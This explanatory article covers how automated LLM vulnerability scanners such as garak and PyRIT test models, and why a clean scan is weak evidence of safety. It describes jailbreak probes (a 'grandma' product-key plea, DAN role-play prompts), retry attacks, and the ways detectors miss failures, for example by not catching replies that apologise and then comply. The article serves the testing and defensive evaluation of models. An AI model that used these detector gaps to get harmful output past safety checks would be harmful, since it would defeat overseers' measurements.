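# What a clean result from an automated LLM vulnerability scan supports

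## How a scanner tests a language model and what a clean result records

An LLM vulnerability scanner is a program that sends hostile prompts to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and automatically scores the replies. The prompts are designed to elicit output the operator does not want, such as slurs, malware or someone's private data. The best-known scanners, including garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Promptfoo, are open-source tools that developers can run on every release.

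Red-teaming comes from cybersecurity, where a "red team" plays the attacker to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. People also red-team language models by hand, but Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *garak*, the paper that introduced the scanner of that name, that this work is hard to replicate, time-consuming and dependent on skilled people, who are in short supply. Their scanner is modelled on Nmap, which finds the machines and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the responses. garak sends prompts to a language model and analyses its replies.

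A clean result is a run that reports no failures, or fewer than the limit the user set. The conclusions it supports depend first on what the scanner records, which is easiest to see by following a single attempt.

### One attempt, from prompt to report

A probe is a set of prompts built to elicit one kind of failure. In garak's probe grandma.Win10, for instance, a supposed user who misses a grandmother begs the model for a Windows 10 product key. The probe passes each prompt to what garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* calls a generator, a wrapper around the target (the model or application under test). The generator handles logins and dropped connections, submits the prompt and collects the replies. garak stores the prompt and its replies in a record called an attempt.

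A detector then checks whether each reply is a failure. Each probe lists its detectors by name, and garak reads those names at the start of the run. The main detector here, productkey.Win5x5, only searches the reply for a text pattern of five groups of five capital letters or digits, joined by hyphens. The detector gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, and another component compares that score with a threshold. Garak's *Scan evaluation* counts a score of 0.5 or higher as a hit by default and anything lower as a pass; NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema* gives the same default. The threshold hardly matters for a text pattern, which is either present or absent, but it does matter for detectors that give intermediate scores.

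The public archive AVID (2026), short for AI Vulnerability Database, lists the outcome of this probe on gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI. There were six replies, and productkey.Win5x5 passed all six. That is a clean result. But the entry has a second row, from a detector called mitigation.MitigationBypass, which searches for stock phrases of refusal and records a hit when it finds none. It passed only five. So one reply contained neither a key in the expected format nor a recognisable refusal. It may have been a harmless bedtime story, or a refusal in unusual words, or a key typed in lower case, which the pattern would miss. The two scores cannot settle which. (The pattern does fire when there is something to match: on the Windows 11 version of the probe, AVID shows one hit in six replies from Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.)

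A user on default settings would never see that second row, because MitigationBypass is an "extended" detector for this probe and garak runs only the primary detector unless the user asks for more.

The gap between two detectors can be much wider. DAN, for "do anything now", is a family of jailbreak prompts that try to get a model to drop its restrictions by having it play a character who has none. The dan.DAN detector in garak only searches replies for three marker strings, such as "DAN Mode enabled". On one DAN probe, AVID records 127 passes out of 127 for gpt-oss-20b from dan.DAN, and 67 out of 127 from MitigationBypass. Sixty replies contained neither a marker nor a stock refusal, and the scores don't show how many of those were harmful. For another probe in the family, garak lists dan.DAN as the primary detector and MitigationBypass as an extended one. If the first probe were set up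 this way, a default run would print only its clean dan.DAN result.

The dan.DAN detector can also be the stricter of the two. In AVID's results for a model from Essential AI, it marked all 127 replies as hits, while MitigationBypass passed 45 of them. The dan.DAN detector tests whether the model took on a role, and MitigationBypass tests whether it failed to refuse, so neither directly tests whether the model did any harm.

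### What the report keeps

A model's replies vary from one try to the next, so garak by default sends each prompt five times. For probes that can scale their number of prompts, it aims for at most 256, so one such probe can produce 1,280 replies. garak then prints one row for each pair of probe and detector. garak's *Reading the results* explains a sample run in which twenty replies from the old model GPT-2 were checked against two keyword lists. The result was a PASS for animal insults and a FAIL, with three hits, for insults about mental disability.

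The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the detector marks as hits. It can make a nearly clean result look better than it is, because an attacker can keep retrying the same prompt. For this reason, garak's *Reporting* also describes hit@k, the chance that at least one of k tries with the same prompt succeeds, averaged over prompts. Suppose 100 prompts get five replies each, and five of the prompts each succeed once. The ASR is 5 in 500, or 1%, but hit@5 is 5%. With no hits, both figures are zero. garak's developers warn against comparing figures from different probes.

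A report can also look clean because part of the test never took place. garak leaves replies it could not score out of the totals, so a line can read 0 out of 0, with no failure recorded because no reply was scored. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, instead marks an attack that ends in an error as passed, according to *Reading the report* in its documentation. Users have to check a separate field to find out that the test did not take place.

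More information is lost when results move between systems. garak writes a full log of every attempt, an HTML summary and a "hit log" that contains only the failures. DefectDojo is a widely used vulnerability tracker, and *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)*, its manual for importing garak results, tells users to upload the hit log rather than the full log. A clean scan therefore reaches the tracker as an empty list that doesn't show how many replies passed or which probes ran.

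### Where the prompts come from and how detectors score replies

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, examined the code of four other scanners and found the same layout in each, a suite of paired components in which one attacks and the other scores. The scanners differ in which attack and scoring components they use.

A scanner can attack inexpensively by sending a fixed set of prompts stored in a file. Every target gets the same test, which makes runs repeatable. Derczynski and colleagues concede that a set plan can make an audit brittle and that it covers only a limited part of the possible inputs. The alternative is an attacker model, a second LLM that writes prompts during the run. An attacker model may tailor its prompts to a description of the application without reading any replies. It adapts only if the target's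 replies shape the next prompt, as in PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, where the attacker model carries on a conversation until the detector reports success or the loop reaches its limit. A clean result from such a run depends on the attacker's skill as well as the target's resistance, and a weak attacker model will produce clean results against almost any target.

String matching is the simplest kind of detector. Derczynski and colleagues note that it catches a single known problem and does not generalise to new ones. Whether a detector is more likely to miss failures or raise false alarms depends on what it searches for. A detector that searches for signs of failure, like dan.DAN, misses any failure that takes an unexpected form. One that searches for signs of refusal, like MitigationBypass, tends to flag refusals as failures when they are worded in unfamiliar ways, though it also misses replies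 that apologise and then comply.

Trained classifiers don't use a word list. garak now includes one for refusals, a small language model that its developers trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples. An LLM detector is a general-purpose model that reads the reply along with instructions on what counts as a failure. Microsoft's *True/False Scorers* explains that those in PyRIT can answer a yes-or-no question about a reply, while others give a grade. The LLM detector in Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* uses a scale on which 0.7 means a substantial violation and 1.0 means full compromise, and by default a score below 0.3 is a pass. garak's threshold is 0.5. The two scales do not measure quite the same thing, but "pass" has no standard meaning across tools.

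Some products combine methods. F5's red-teaming service first compares the reply with a list of known refusal phrases, and an LLM checks for refusal only if no phrase matches. The service evaluates the reply for a vulnerability only if both checks find no refusal. This saves money, but a reply that opens with "I cannot help with that" and then helps would presumably never reach the evaluation.

All these detectors make mistakes. Brokman and colleagues measured error rates of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks, and *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that garak's reported scores can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the detector used.

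### The main tools

garak belongs to the chip maker NVIDIA. The current release, garak 0.18.0, has more than 190 probes and works on anything from a bare model to a full application with filters and tools around it. In 2024 it relied mostly on fixed prompts and string matching. It now mixes fixed and adaptive probes, but a default run still uses only those that the developers have marked as active.

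Microsoft's PyRIT is mainly a Python framework in which a security team scripts its own attacks, including long conversations, rather than a ready-made test. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists its latest version as 1.1.0, from September 2026. Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI, has been at version 0.125.1 since October. It combines ordinary quality tests with red teaming, and developers can set it to run automatically whenever they change their code.

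Giskard comes from a company of the same name, which also sells a commercial platform. The newest part of its open-source library, giskard-agents 1.0.6, dates from October 2026. In the 2024 version that Brokman and colleagues examined, the user describes the application, one LLM can draft requirements for it, and another writes prompts meant to make the application violate them.

CyberSecEval, from Meta, mainly tests the code that models write. One test gives the model the ten lines that precede a known piece of insecure code, and the detector checks whether the model reproduces the flaw. Brokman and colleagues measured garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2, and both tools have since had many releases.

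CyberSecEval's detector draws on the older practice of scanning ordinary software. It runs rules through static analyzers, which examine source code without executing it and flag suspicious patterns, such as user input that flows unchecked into a database query. Web scanners, another kind of software scanner, send requests to a running website, some deliberately malformed, and inspect the responses for signs of a flaw. Software scanners are a useful comparison because researchers can run them on programs whose flaws they already know and count the misses, whereas nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a language model.

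### Hits, passes and misses

Counting a scanner's misses requires a few terms. As a hypothetical example, suppose a scan yields 1,000 replies and careful people then read every one.

| | Detector marks a hit | Detector marks a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reply is a failure | 30 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Reply is not a failure | 20 false positives | 940 true negatives |

The ASR is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, although the real failure rate is 4%. Recall is the share of real failures that the scanner reports, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. The false omission rate is the share of passes that are actually failures, here 10 out of 950, or about 1.1%.

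In a clean run, the detector flags no replies, so every scored reply is either a true negative or a false negative, and the report gives only their combined total. The false omission rate therefore equals the real failure rate among the scored replies. The scan can help estimate that rate only if the detector's recall is known, and recall has to be measured separately, on replies that people have labelled.

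A detector's general rating is a poor guide to how many failures it misses. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* ranks detectors by F1, which gives equal weight to recall and to precision, the share of hits that are real. A clean result has no hits, so precision is irrelevant to it. A detector with perfect precision is rated "Excellent", the top tier, once its recall passes two thirds, so it may miss almost one failure in three.

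### Five claims

People use clean results to support quite different claims. Five of them, each asking more of the evidence than the one before:

1. The detector recorded no hit.
2. No reply to these prompts was a failure.
3. Failures are rare on prompts like these.
4. The deployed system withstands people who adapt.
5. The system is fit to deploy.

Most of the evidence about scanners concerns whether one of these claims follows from the one before. For the grandmother probe, claim 1 means that none of the six replies contained a string formatted like a product key, which anyone can check in the log. Claim 2 means that none of the replies gave away a key in any form. Whether claim 2 follows from claim 1 depends on the detector's recall, which researchers measure with hand-labelled replies and, for software scanners, with planted flaws.

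Claim 3 also covers other replies that the model might have given, and similar pleas that the probe does not include. How well the six replies support it depends partly on the sample size, which is small, and partly on whether the prompts in the file resemble the ones that matter.

The sampling logic fails for claim 4 because an attacker keeps whatever prompts work rather than drawing them at random, and may ask for the key in pieces or in another language. The deployed system may also differ from the one the developer scanned, because operators update models in service, sometimes from day to day, as Derczynski and colleagues observe. The relevant evidence comes from studies of coverage, tests by adaptive attackers, and the record of websites that held a certificate from a passing scan.

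Claim 5 adds a judgement about the stakes. The same reply can be a serious breach in a bank's customer service but not matter in a tool for novelists, and the scanner's default probes contain nothing about either business.

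## What zero recorded failures implies statistically

Passing the grandmother probe six times out of six is weak evidence that gpt-oss-20b rarely gives away product keys. A model that gave one away in every tenth reply would still pass all six times 53% of the time. Working the same arithmetic backwards gives the highest hit rate that is still plausible after a clean result.

### The rule of three

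Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of a hit, and no attempt affects another. The chance of seeing no hits in n attempts is then (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows, and at some value of p it reaches 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call that value the upper 95% bound. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

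The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularized this "rule of three" in medicine with their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Surgeons have the same problem as scanner users, since an operation may have no recorded deaths only because few patients have had it. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged doctors to remember the rule whenever they read of a zero complication rate, and gave it for samples above 30.

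For 100 clean attempts, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.95%. For the six replies to the grandmother probe, it is 39%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean attempts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The bound means that if the true rate were any higher, a run this clean would happen less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below it. Calculating a probability for this particular target requires a prior, a statement of which rates seemed likely before the scan. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, suggest a simple prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 100 passes, this prior gives a 95% probability that the true rate is below 2.92%, which is almost the same as the earlier bound, and an expected rate of about 1%.

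Another common "know-nothing" prior, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. It puts the limit at 1.9% and the average at 0.5%. The two know-nothing priors therefore give averages that differ by a factor of two, and with no hits, the data cannot show which is closer to the truth. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues from this kind of conflict that analysts should put what they already know into the prior. A developer whose last three releases each failed 2% of the same prompts has such knowledge, and should treat a clean run on the fourth release as a change that needs explaining as well as good news.

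The rule of three also misleads when people combine several bounds, because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, its pessimism compounds. If ten probes each have 100 clean attempts, the bound on each probe's hit rate is 2.95%. Setting all ten rates at their bounds gives a 26% chance of at least one hit when each probe is tried once. But ten rates that high would almost never have left all 1,000 attempts clean. A joint calculation puts the bound on the chance of at least one hit at 2.95%.

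### When the detector misses failures

The rule of three bounds only the rate of hits, which are the attempts the detector marks as failures. If the detector catches a share R of the real failures (its recall), the hit rate is at least R times the failure rate, so the failure rate is at most the bound on hits divided by R. With a recall of 0.63, estimated from hand-labelled replies, 100 clean attempts imply a real failure rate of at most 4.7%.

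| Attempts, all passes | Upper 95% bound on hits | Upper 95% bound on failures at recall 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 62% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.7% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1,280 | 0.23% | 0.37% |

False alarms do not invalidate this calculation, because they can only add hits. The weak point is R, which is estimated from a limited set of labelled replies, so it has a margin of error and may be quite different for a new target's failures. In an extreme case, a model might comply with harmful requests without ever printing one of the dan.DAN detector's three marker strings. The detector's recall for that model would be zero, and even a million passes would put no upper bound on its failure rate.

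Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from screening results. It uses recall and also specificity, S, the share of harmless replies that the detector correctly passes. If h is the observed hit rate, the corrected failure rate is:

(h + S − 1) / (R + S − 1)

In the hypothetical scan of 1,000 replies, the hit rate was 5%, recall was 75% and specificity was 940 out of 960, or 97.9%. The formula gives 4%, the same rate the careful readers found.

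On a clean run, though, the correction does nothing useful. When h is zero, the corrected failure rate is zero if specificity is perfect and negative if it is not. A failure rate can't be negative, so analysts round negative results up to zero. Recall affects a clean result only through the upper bound.

A strongly negative value is still worth checking. A detector with 95% specificity should wrongly flag about five of every 100 harmless replies, and has only a 0.6% chance of flagging none. If it flags none, the most likely explanations are that its specificity was measured on replies unlike these or that it was not working.

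### The intervals that scanners print

Most evaluation tools leave the user to do these calculations. Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that Promptfoo, for example, reports no measure of uncertainty. By default, garak prints a 95% confidence interval next to the ASR once a row has at least 30 scored replies.

garak computes the interval with the bootstrap. This method treats the observed replies as a stand-in for all the replies the model might give. It draws a new sample of the same size from them, allowing repeats, works out the hit rate, and does this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates form the interval. If 50 of 1,000 replies were hits, some of the new samples would have 40 hits and others 60, and the spread shows how far chance could have moved the result.

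When a scan records no hits, every bootstrap resample contains only passes, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if it were certain that failures never happen. garak corrects for detector errors where it has measurements of them, but the Rogan and Gladen formula shows that this kind of correction cannot raise an estimate of zero. The manual describes no special case for clean runs, and the command-line reference of garak (2026) lists only "bootstrap" and "none" as interval methods. Unless the code makes an exception that the manual leaves out, a clean row of 30 replies and a clean row of 1,280 get the same zero-width interval, although the rule of three gives upper bounds of 9.5% and 0.23% respectively.

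When an observed proportion is exactly 0 or 1, a function for diagnostic tests in a package that the R Project distributes makes an exception and generates a substitute bootstrap sample.

The textbook interval fails in the same way. It adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and Bowyer and colleagues point out that the standard error is zero when every answer is the same. They also generated thousands of artificial datasets with known true rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With small samples, the textbook interval and the bootstrap did so much less often than their stated confidence level. The Wilson interval, which standard statistical software includes, and the simple Bayesian interval both did well, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend these two. Arawjo also warns against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items, based on simulations. For 0 hits in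 100, the Wilson interval's upper limit is 3.7%. This is a little higher than the rule of three gives because the Wilson interval splits its 5% error between the two ends.

The second gap in garak's intervals is detector error. According to the reporting page, when garak has no performance figures for a detector, it calculates the interval as if the detector were perfect, though the configuration guide says the bootstrap requires those figures. The developers have not tested every detector against labelled replies, and the labels come partly from language models. The manual's example file, dated January 2026, lists 38 evaluated detectors. For all the others, a printed interval accounts for chance in the sampling but not for failures the detector missed.

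### Which attempts count

The rule of three needs a value for n, the number of trials, and a scan's trials can be counted in several ways. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* warns that research groups define an "attempt" and a "success" differently, and that such choices can move a reported rate by 50 percentage points or more. On a clean run, these choices leave the reported rate at zero but change what it implies about the true failure rate.

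A full-sized garak probe sends 256 prompts and collects five replies to each. If the claim is only about those exact prompts, and the model generates each reply afresh, all 1,280 replies count and the upper bound on the average hit rate is 0.23%. The bound holds even if some prompts work better than others, because a mixture of high and low rates is less likely to produce a clean result than a uniform rate with the same average. But the average can hide a bad prompt, because each was tried only five times, and one that works 45% of the time would still produce no hits in one run out of twenty.

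Five replies to one prompt provide less evidence about other prompts like these than single replies to five different prompts would, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of replies by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per prompt and ρ measures how closely they agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,280 replies count as about 427 independent ones and the bound rises to 0.7%. If ρ is 1, they count as 256 and the bound rises to 1.2%.

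A clean run can't be used to estimate ρ because its replies never differ, so the estimate has to come from a run that produced some hits. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) follows the same logic for runs with mixed results and recommends resampling whole inputs rather than single outputs. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment for clustered questions still gave unreliable intervals in small samples.

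Prompts form clusters too. If all 256 are rewordings of one trick, a model that has learned to refuse that trick will pass them all. Those 256 passes provide little more evidence about other tricks than a single pass would. garak requires at least 30 replies to compute an interval, but six prompts are enough to reach that minimum at the default setting of five replies per prompt.

The harder assumption to meet is random sampling, because the tested prompts were not drawn at random from the ones that matter. Developers write a probe around an attack they have heard of, often one that worked on an older model, and model makers can read the same probe files. The bound applies to prompts drawn the same way as the tested ones, and it is hard to say what population a hand-picked file represents. A note from NIST, the US standards agency, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*,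 describes a similar problem with common ways of analysing benchmarks, which rely on unstated assumptions and mix up different notions of performance.

Two clean results may not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike quantities or rest on poor measurements. A 0% from six replies and a 0% from 1,280 support very different upper bounds on the failure rate, and if the prompts or detectors differ, even the bounds are not comparable.

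### Retries

An attacker needs only one success. After 100 clean attempts, the success rate could still plausibly be as high as 2.95% per attempt. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Adjusting for a recall of 0.63 raises the plausible maximum to 4.7% and that chance to 91%.

These are worst cases, and the expected figure is lower. If all failure rates are assumed equally likely before testing, the chance of at least one hit in the next m attempts after n passes is m / (n + m + 1). After 100 passes, this is 33% for 50 more attempts and about 50% for 100 more.

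Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the same even odds for ordinary software in 1993. A program that has run for a given time without failing has roughly a 50% chance of running that long again without failing, if nothing else is known about it. They were concerned with systems such as aircraft controls, where designers wanted fewer than one failure in a billion hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take more than 100,000 years. A milder version of the problem applies to language models, since a popular one answers more prompts in a minute than a scan sends in a day.

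garak's hit@k measure brings retries into the report. For each prompt it considers every way of choosing k of the replies and computes the share of those choices that contain a hit. A prompt with one hit in five replies scores 20% at k = 1, 40% at k = 2 and 100% at k = 5.

But k cannot exceed the number of replies to the prompt. With the default of five replies per prompt, the report stops at hit@5, and any estimate for 50 or 1,000 retries has to be extrapolated.

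Compounding the average success rate is a bad way to predict what happens when an attacker keeps retrying the same request, because the rate can differ between requests. Suppose the average is 2.95%. If every request has that same rate, 50 tries per request will succeed at least once on 78% of them. If instead 2.95% of requests always work and the rest never do, 50 tries will still succeed on only 2.95%. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated this variation by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the results of 100 attempts per harmful request. They used it to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

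Feng and colleagues also show that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one method that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a rival on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A target that looks safest against single attempts may not be the safest when attacks are repeated.

Their method needs some successful attempts, though. If every attempt at every request failed, the best-fitting curve puts every success rate at zero and predicts that all further attempts would fail, however many are made.

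### Forecasting failures that the scan did not see

Research on fuzzing offers one way to estimate the chance of an unseen failure from a test that found none. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Marcel Böhme and colleagues treat this like a biologist's search for new species, in which many species seen only once suggest that others remain unseen. If 20 of the program's behaviours have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 inputs, the chance that the next input reveals a new behaviour is about 20 in 1,000, or 2%. An unseen bug would be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input reveals one should be no higher than that.

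The estimate uses information that a pass/fail count leaves out. Applying it to a language model would first require a good way to sort replies into kinds. It also has a weakness that matters for adaptive attackers. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found that such estimators greatly underestimate the risk when the fuzzer learns from earlier inputs, because its chance of hitting a given bug rises as it runs.

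*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to measure risk in prompts that have never produced a failure. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. A tester with access to these probabilities can compute the chance that a prompt produces a particular sentence, such as a recipe for chlorine gas, by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, without waiting for the model to write it. This method can distinguish a prompt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the sentence from one with a one-in-a-million chance, while a scanner would record a clean pass for both.

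A clean scan by itself gives no forecast of risk on untested prompts, but Jones and colleagues used the ten riskiest prompts in a test set to forecast the highest risk in a much larger one. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the highest risks lie close to a straight line as the number of prompts grows, and the forecast extends that line. They tried the method on four Claude models, with machine-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From at most 1,000 test prompts, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time. It was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but a factor of ten is a wide margin.

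Most LLM scanners have access only to the text of a reply, so they would have to estimate these chances by sending each prompt many times. Jones and colleagues also did this in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which required at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts also depend on later prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts and on attackers not adapting. Within those limits, this is the most direct evidence so far that a test with no visible failures can still be used to predict rare ones.

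### How far a clean scan should shift a prior belief

Some weaknesses, such as a particular flaw in a web form, are either present or absent rather than occurring at some rate. The user of a software scanner wants to know how likely such a flaw is after a clean scan. By Bayes' rule, if the scanner never raises false alarms, a clean scan multiplies the odds of the flaw by the scanner's miss rate.

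A clean result from a scanner that misses many vulnerabilities is only weak evidence that a program has none. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a program contains one vulnerability, or odds of 1 to 1. If the scanner misses 47% of vulnerabilities, a clean result lowers the odds to 0.47 to 1, a probability of 32%. If it misses 80%, the probability is still 44%. Both miss rates come from experiments on code with known vulnerabilities.

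False alarms make a clean result even weaker evidence that a program lacks the flaw. If a scanner flags 20% of programs with the flaw and 20% of those without it, 80% of each group gets a clean result. A program with a 50% probability of having the flaw before the scan therefore still has a 50% probability after a clean result.

A clean scan is better evidence that a program doesn't have many vulnerabilities than that it has none. If a program had ten vulnerabilities, a scanner with an 80% chance of missing each one, independently of the others, would miss them all only 11% of the time. Even a weak scanner can therefore help rule out a large number of vulnerabilities. Running the same static analyzer twice adds nothing, because it will miss the same vulnerabilities again, and running a second scanner helps only to the extent that it misses different ones.

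With an LLM scanner, the chance of missing a weakness depends on the prompts as well as the detector. If a weakness causes a failure in 5% of replies to a probe and the detector has a recall of 0.63, the chance that 100 independent attempts all pass is about 4%. A clean run would then lower a 50% prior probability that the weakness exists to roughly 4%. If none of the probe's prompts can trigger the weakness, the run will be clean whether or not the weakness exists, so the probability stays at 50%.

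## Experiments: software scanners run on code with known vulnerabilities

Applying Bayes' rule requires a miss rate. Researchers measure a software scanner's miss rate by running it on programs with documented vulnerabilities and counting the vulnerabilities it fails to report. Most collections of such programs draw on CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that gives each disclosed software flaw its own number. An entry often links to the patch that fixed the flaw, which shows researchers where in the code the flaw was.

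It can be hard to decide whether a scanner has found a known flaw. A static analyzer can raise many alerts on a large program, and some of them point to the function that contains the flaw but report a different problem. The same run can therefore give very different miss rates, depending on how strictly researchers match alerts to flaws.

### Six analyzers on 192 flaws in C programs

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) ran six static analyzers on 27 open-source programs, including OpenSSL, PHP and FFmpeg. Five of the analyzers were free, and the sixth was a commercial product that the researchers do not name. The programs had 1.15 million lines of code and 192 known vulnerabilities. The researchers switched on every check relevant to these vulnerabilities, which gave the analyzers a better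 chance of finding them than the default settings would have.

They compared alerts with flaws function by function, under four rules of increasing or differing strictness:

| What counts as finding a vulnerability | Missed by the best single tool | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Any alert in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| An alert of the right type in at least one affected function | 70% | 57% |
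| Any alert in every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| An alert of the right type in every affected function | 80% | 69% |

The paper's abstract gives the result as 47% to 80% missed, which reads like a range from the best tool to the worst. In fact all four figures belong to the commercial analyzer, which did best under every rule. The next-best tool missed about 70% even under the most lenient one. (CodeQL, an analyzer from GitHub, had a handicap. It produced no results for one group of programs after more than two weeks of running, and the researchers scored it as missing all 59 vulnerabilities there.)

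The first row is the most relevant to someone reading a clean report. If a scanner raises an alert of the wrong type, the report is not clean, and a developer who follows up the alert might notice the real problem.

Combinations of tools found more vulnerabilities than the commercial analyzer alone, but they also flagged an extra 15% of all functions. Under the first rule, the best combination used five of the six tools and found 34 more vulnerabilities, a gain of 17 percentage points. Under the strictest rule, the gain was 21 vulnerabilities, or 11 points. (The paper's summary gives the gains as 21 to 34 percentage points, but those are the counts. Its 43% in the third row also looks like a mistake, since the 30 additional vulnerabilities it reports there would leave 48% missed.) Part of the gain must be luck, because flagging another 15% of functions at random would catch at least 15% of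 the vulnerabilities the commercial analyzer missed, which is about 7 of the 17 points.

The tools did best on errors in handling memory and on missing checks for exceptional conditions. When an alert had to be of the right type to count, they found two of the 19 vulnerabilities in two other classes, faulty control flow and unfiltered input. A clean result from these analyzers is therefore much weaker evidence against some kinds of flaw than against others.

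### Seven tools on Java programs

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, selected seven free, maintained and well-documented tools from an initial 161. They assembled 165 Java programs with one known vulnerability each, and three security experts checked the exact location of every flaw. To be credited with a detection, a tool had to flag the right method (Java's term for a function) with the right type of weakness. The researchers then corrected the matches by hand.

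Horusec found the most, 21 of the 165 vulnerabilities (12.7%). SpotBugs with a security plug-in found 17, CodeQL found 11, and Contrast found one.

Together, the seven tools found 48 of the 165 vulnerabilities (29.1%) and missed 117 (70.9%). The paper's abstract is confusing because it gives this combined miss rate but also says that the selected tools detect only 12.7% of the vulnerabilities, which is the detection rate of Horusec alone. Later papers that quote 70.9% as the combined miss rate are correct.

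The matching rule made a large difference here too. Semgrep, a popular open-source analyzer, raised some alert in a vulnerable file for 60 of the 165 programs, but it found the vulnerability in nine under the strict rule.

Li and colleagues also worked out why the tools had missed the 117 vulnerabilities. No tool had a relevant rule for three of them. Another 24 were hard for any static analysis to detect, such as flaws that let an attacker exhaust the machine's memory. The tools had rules for the types of the other 90, but the rules were too crude to recognise them. Contrast's documentation covered the types of 113 of the vulnerabilities tested, but the tool found only one. A list of supported weakness types is therefore poor evidence of what a tool will catch.

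Horusec would have alerted a user to another 49 of the flaws through a component that compares a program's third-party libraries with a list of versions known to be vulnerable. The researchers did not count these because looking up a list is not static analysis. The check is useful, but it only finds flaws that somebody has already published.

In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), Andrew Habib and Michael Pradel ran three widely used bug detectors on 15 Java projects with 594 known bugs. The detectors missed 95.5% of them, according to Lipp and colleagues, though many of the bugs had nothing to do with security. *A Comprehensive Study on Quality Assurance Tools for Java* (2023) suggests why general bugs are hard to detect. It examined 30 bugs that six tools had all missed and found that 19 depended on knowledge of a particular field. One of the missed bugs was a matrix calculation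 with its columns in the wrong order, which no general rule would identify as a mistake.

In a 2024 study, Wachiraphan Charoenwet and colleagues tested scanners on 815 code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ projects. A single tool could raise a warning in the vulnerable functions for 52% of the changes, but at least 76% of the warnings in those functions were unrelated to the vulnerability.

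### Why planted bugs are easier to find

The same kinds of tool detect a much larger share of flaws that were planted deliberately. Lipp and colleagues cite many evaluations on synthetic test suites with detection rates around 80%. In one, the rate was 79% for Infer, an analyzer from Meta that was among the three weakest tools when Lipp and colleagues tested it on real flaws.

Li and colleagues ran their seven tools on both synthetic and real code. The synthetic suite was the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java test cases, about half of which have a genuine flaw. Contrast came first on this benchmark, with an F1 score of 84.4%, but found only one of the 165 vulnerabilities in the real code.

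Path traversal flaws show why scanners catch more synthetic flaws than real ones. CodeQL and SpotBugs caught all the synthetic path traversal cases but only 16.7% of the real ones. In a path traversal attack, the attacker supplies a file name such as "../../passwords" to reach files outside the folder that a program is supposed to stay in. A typical synthetic case reads a file name from a browser cookie and uses it to open a file a few lines later, so an analyzer only has to connect the two lines. In a real example from the benchmark, one method receives the path, cleans it up inadequately and stores it, and a second method later reads the stored value and opens the file. To find this flaw, an analyzer has to follow the data between the methods and recognise that the cleaning step isn't good enough.

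Planted bugs are often small edits to a single instruction, such as reading one element past the end of a list. Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues at NIST found in *Evaluating Bug Finders* (2015) that complex code is a major obstacle for static analyzers, and synthetic test cases contain very little complex code. Vendors can also tune their rules to a public test suite, intentionally or not.

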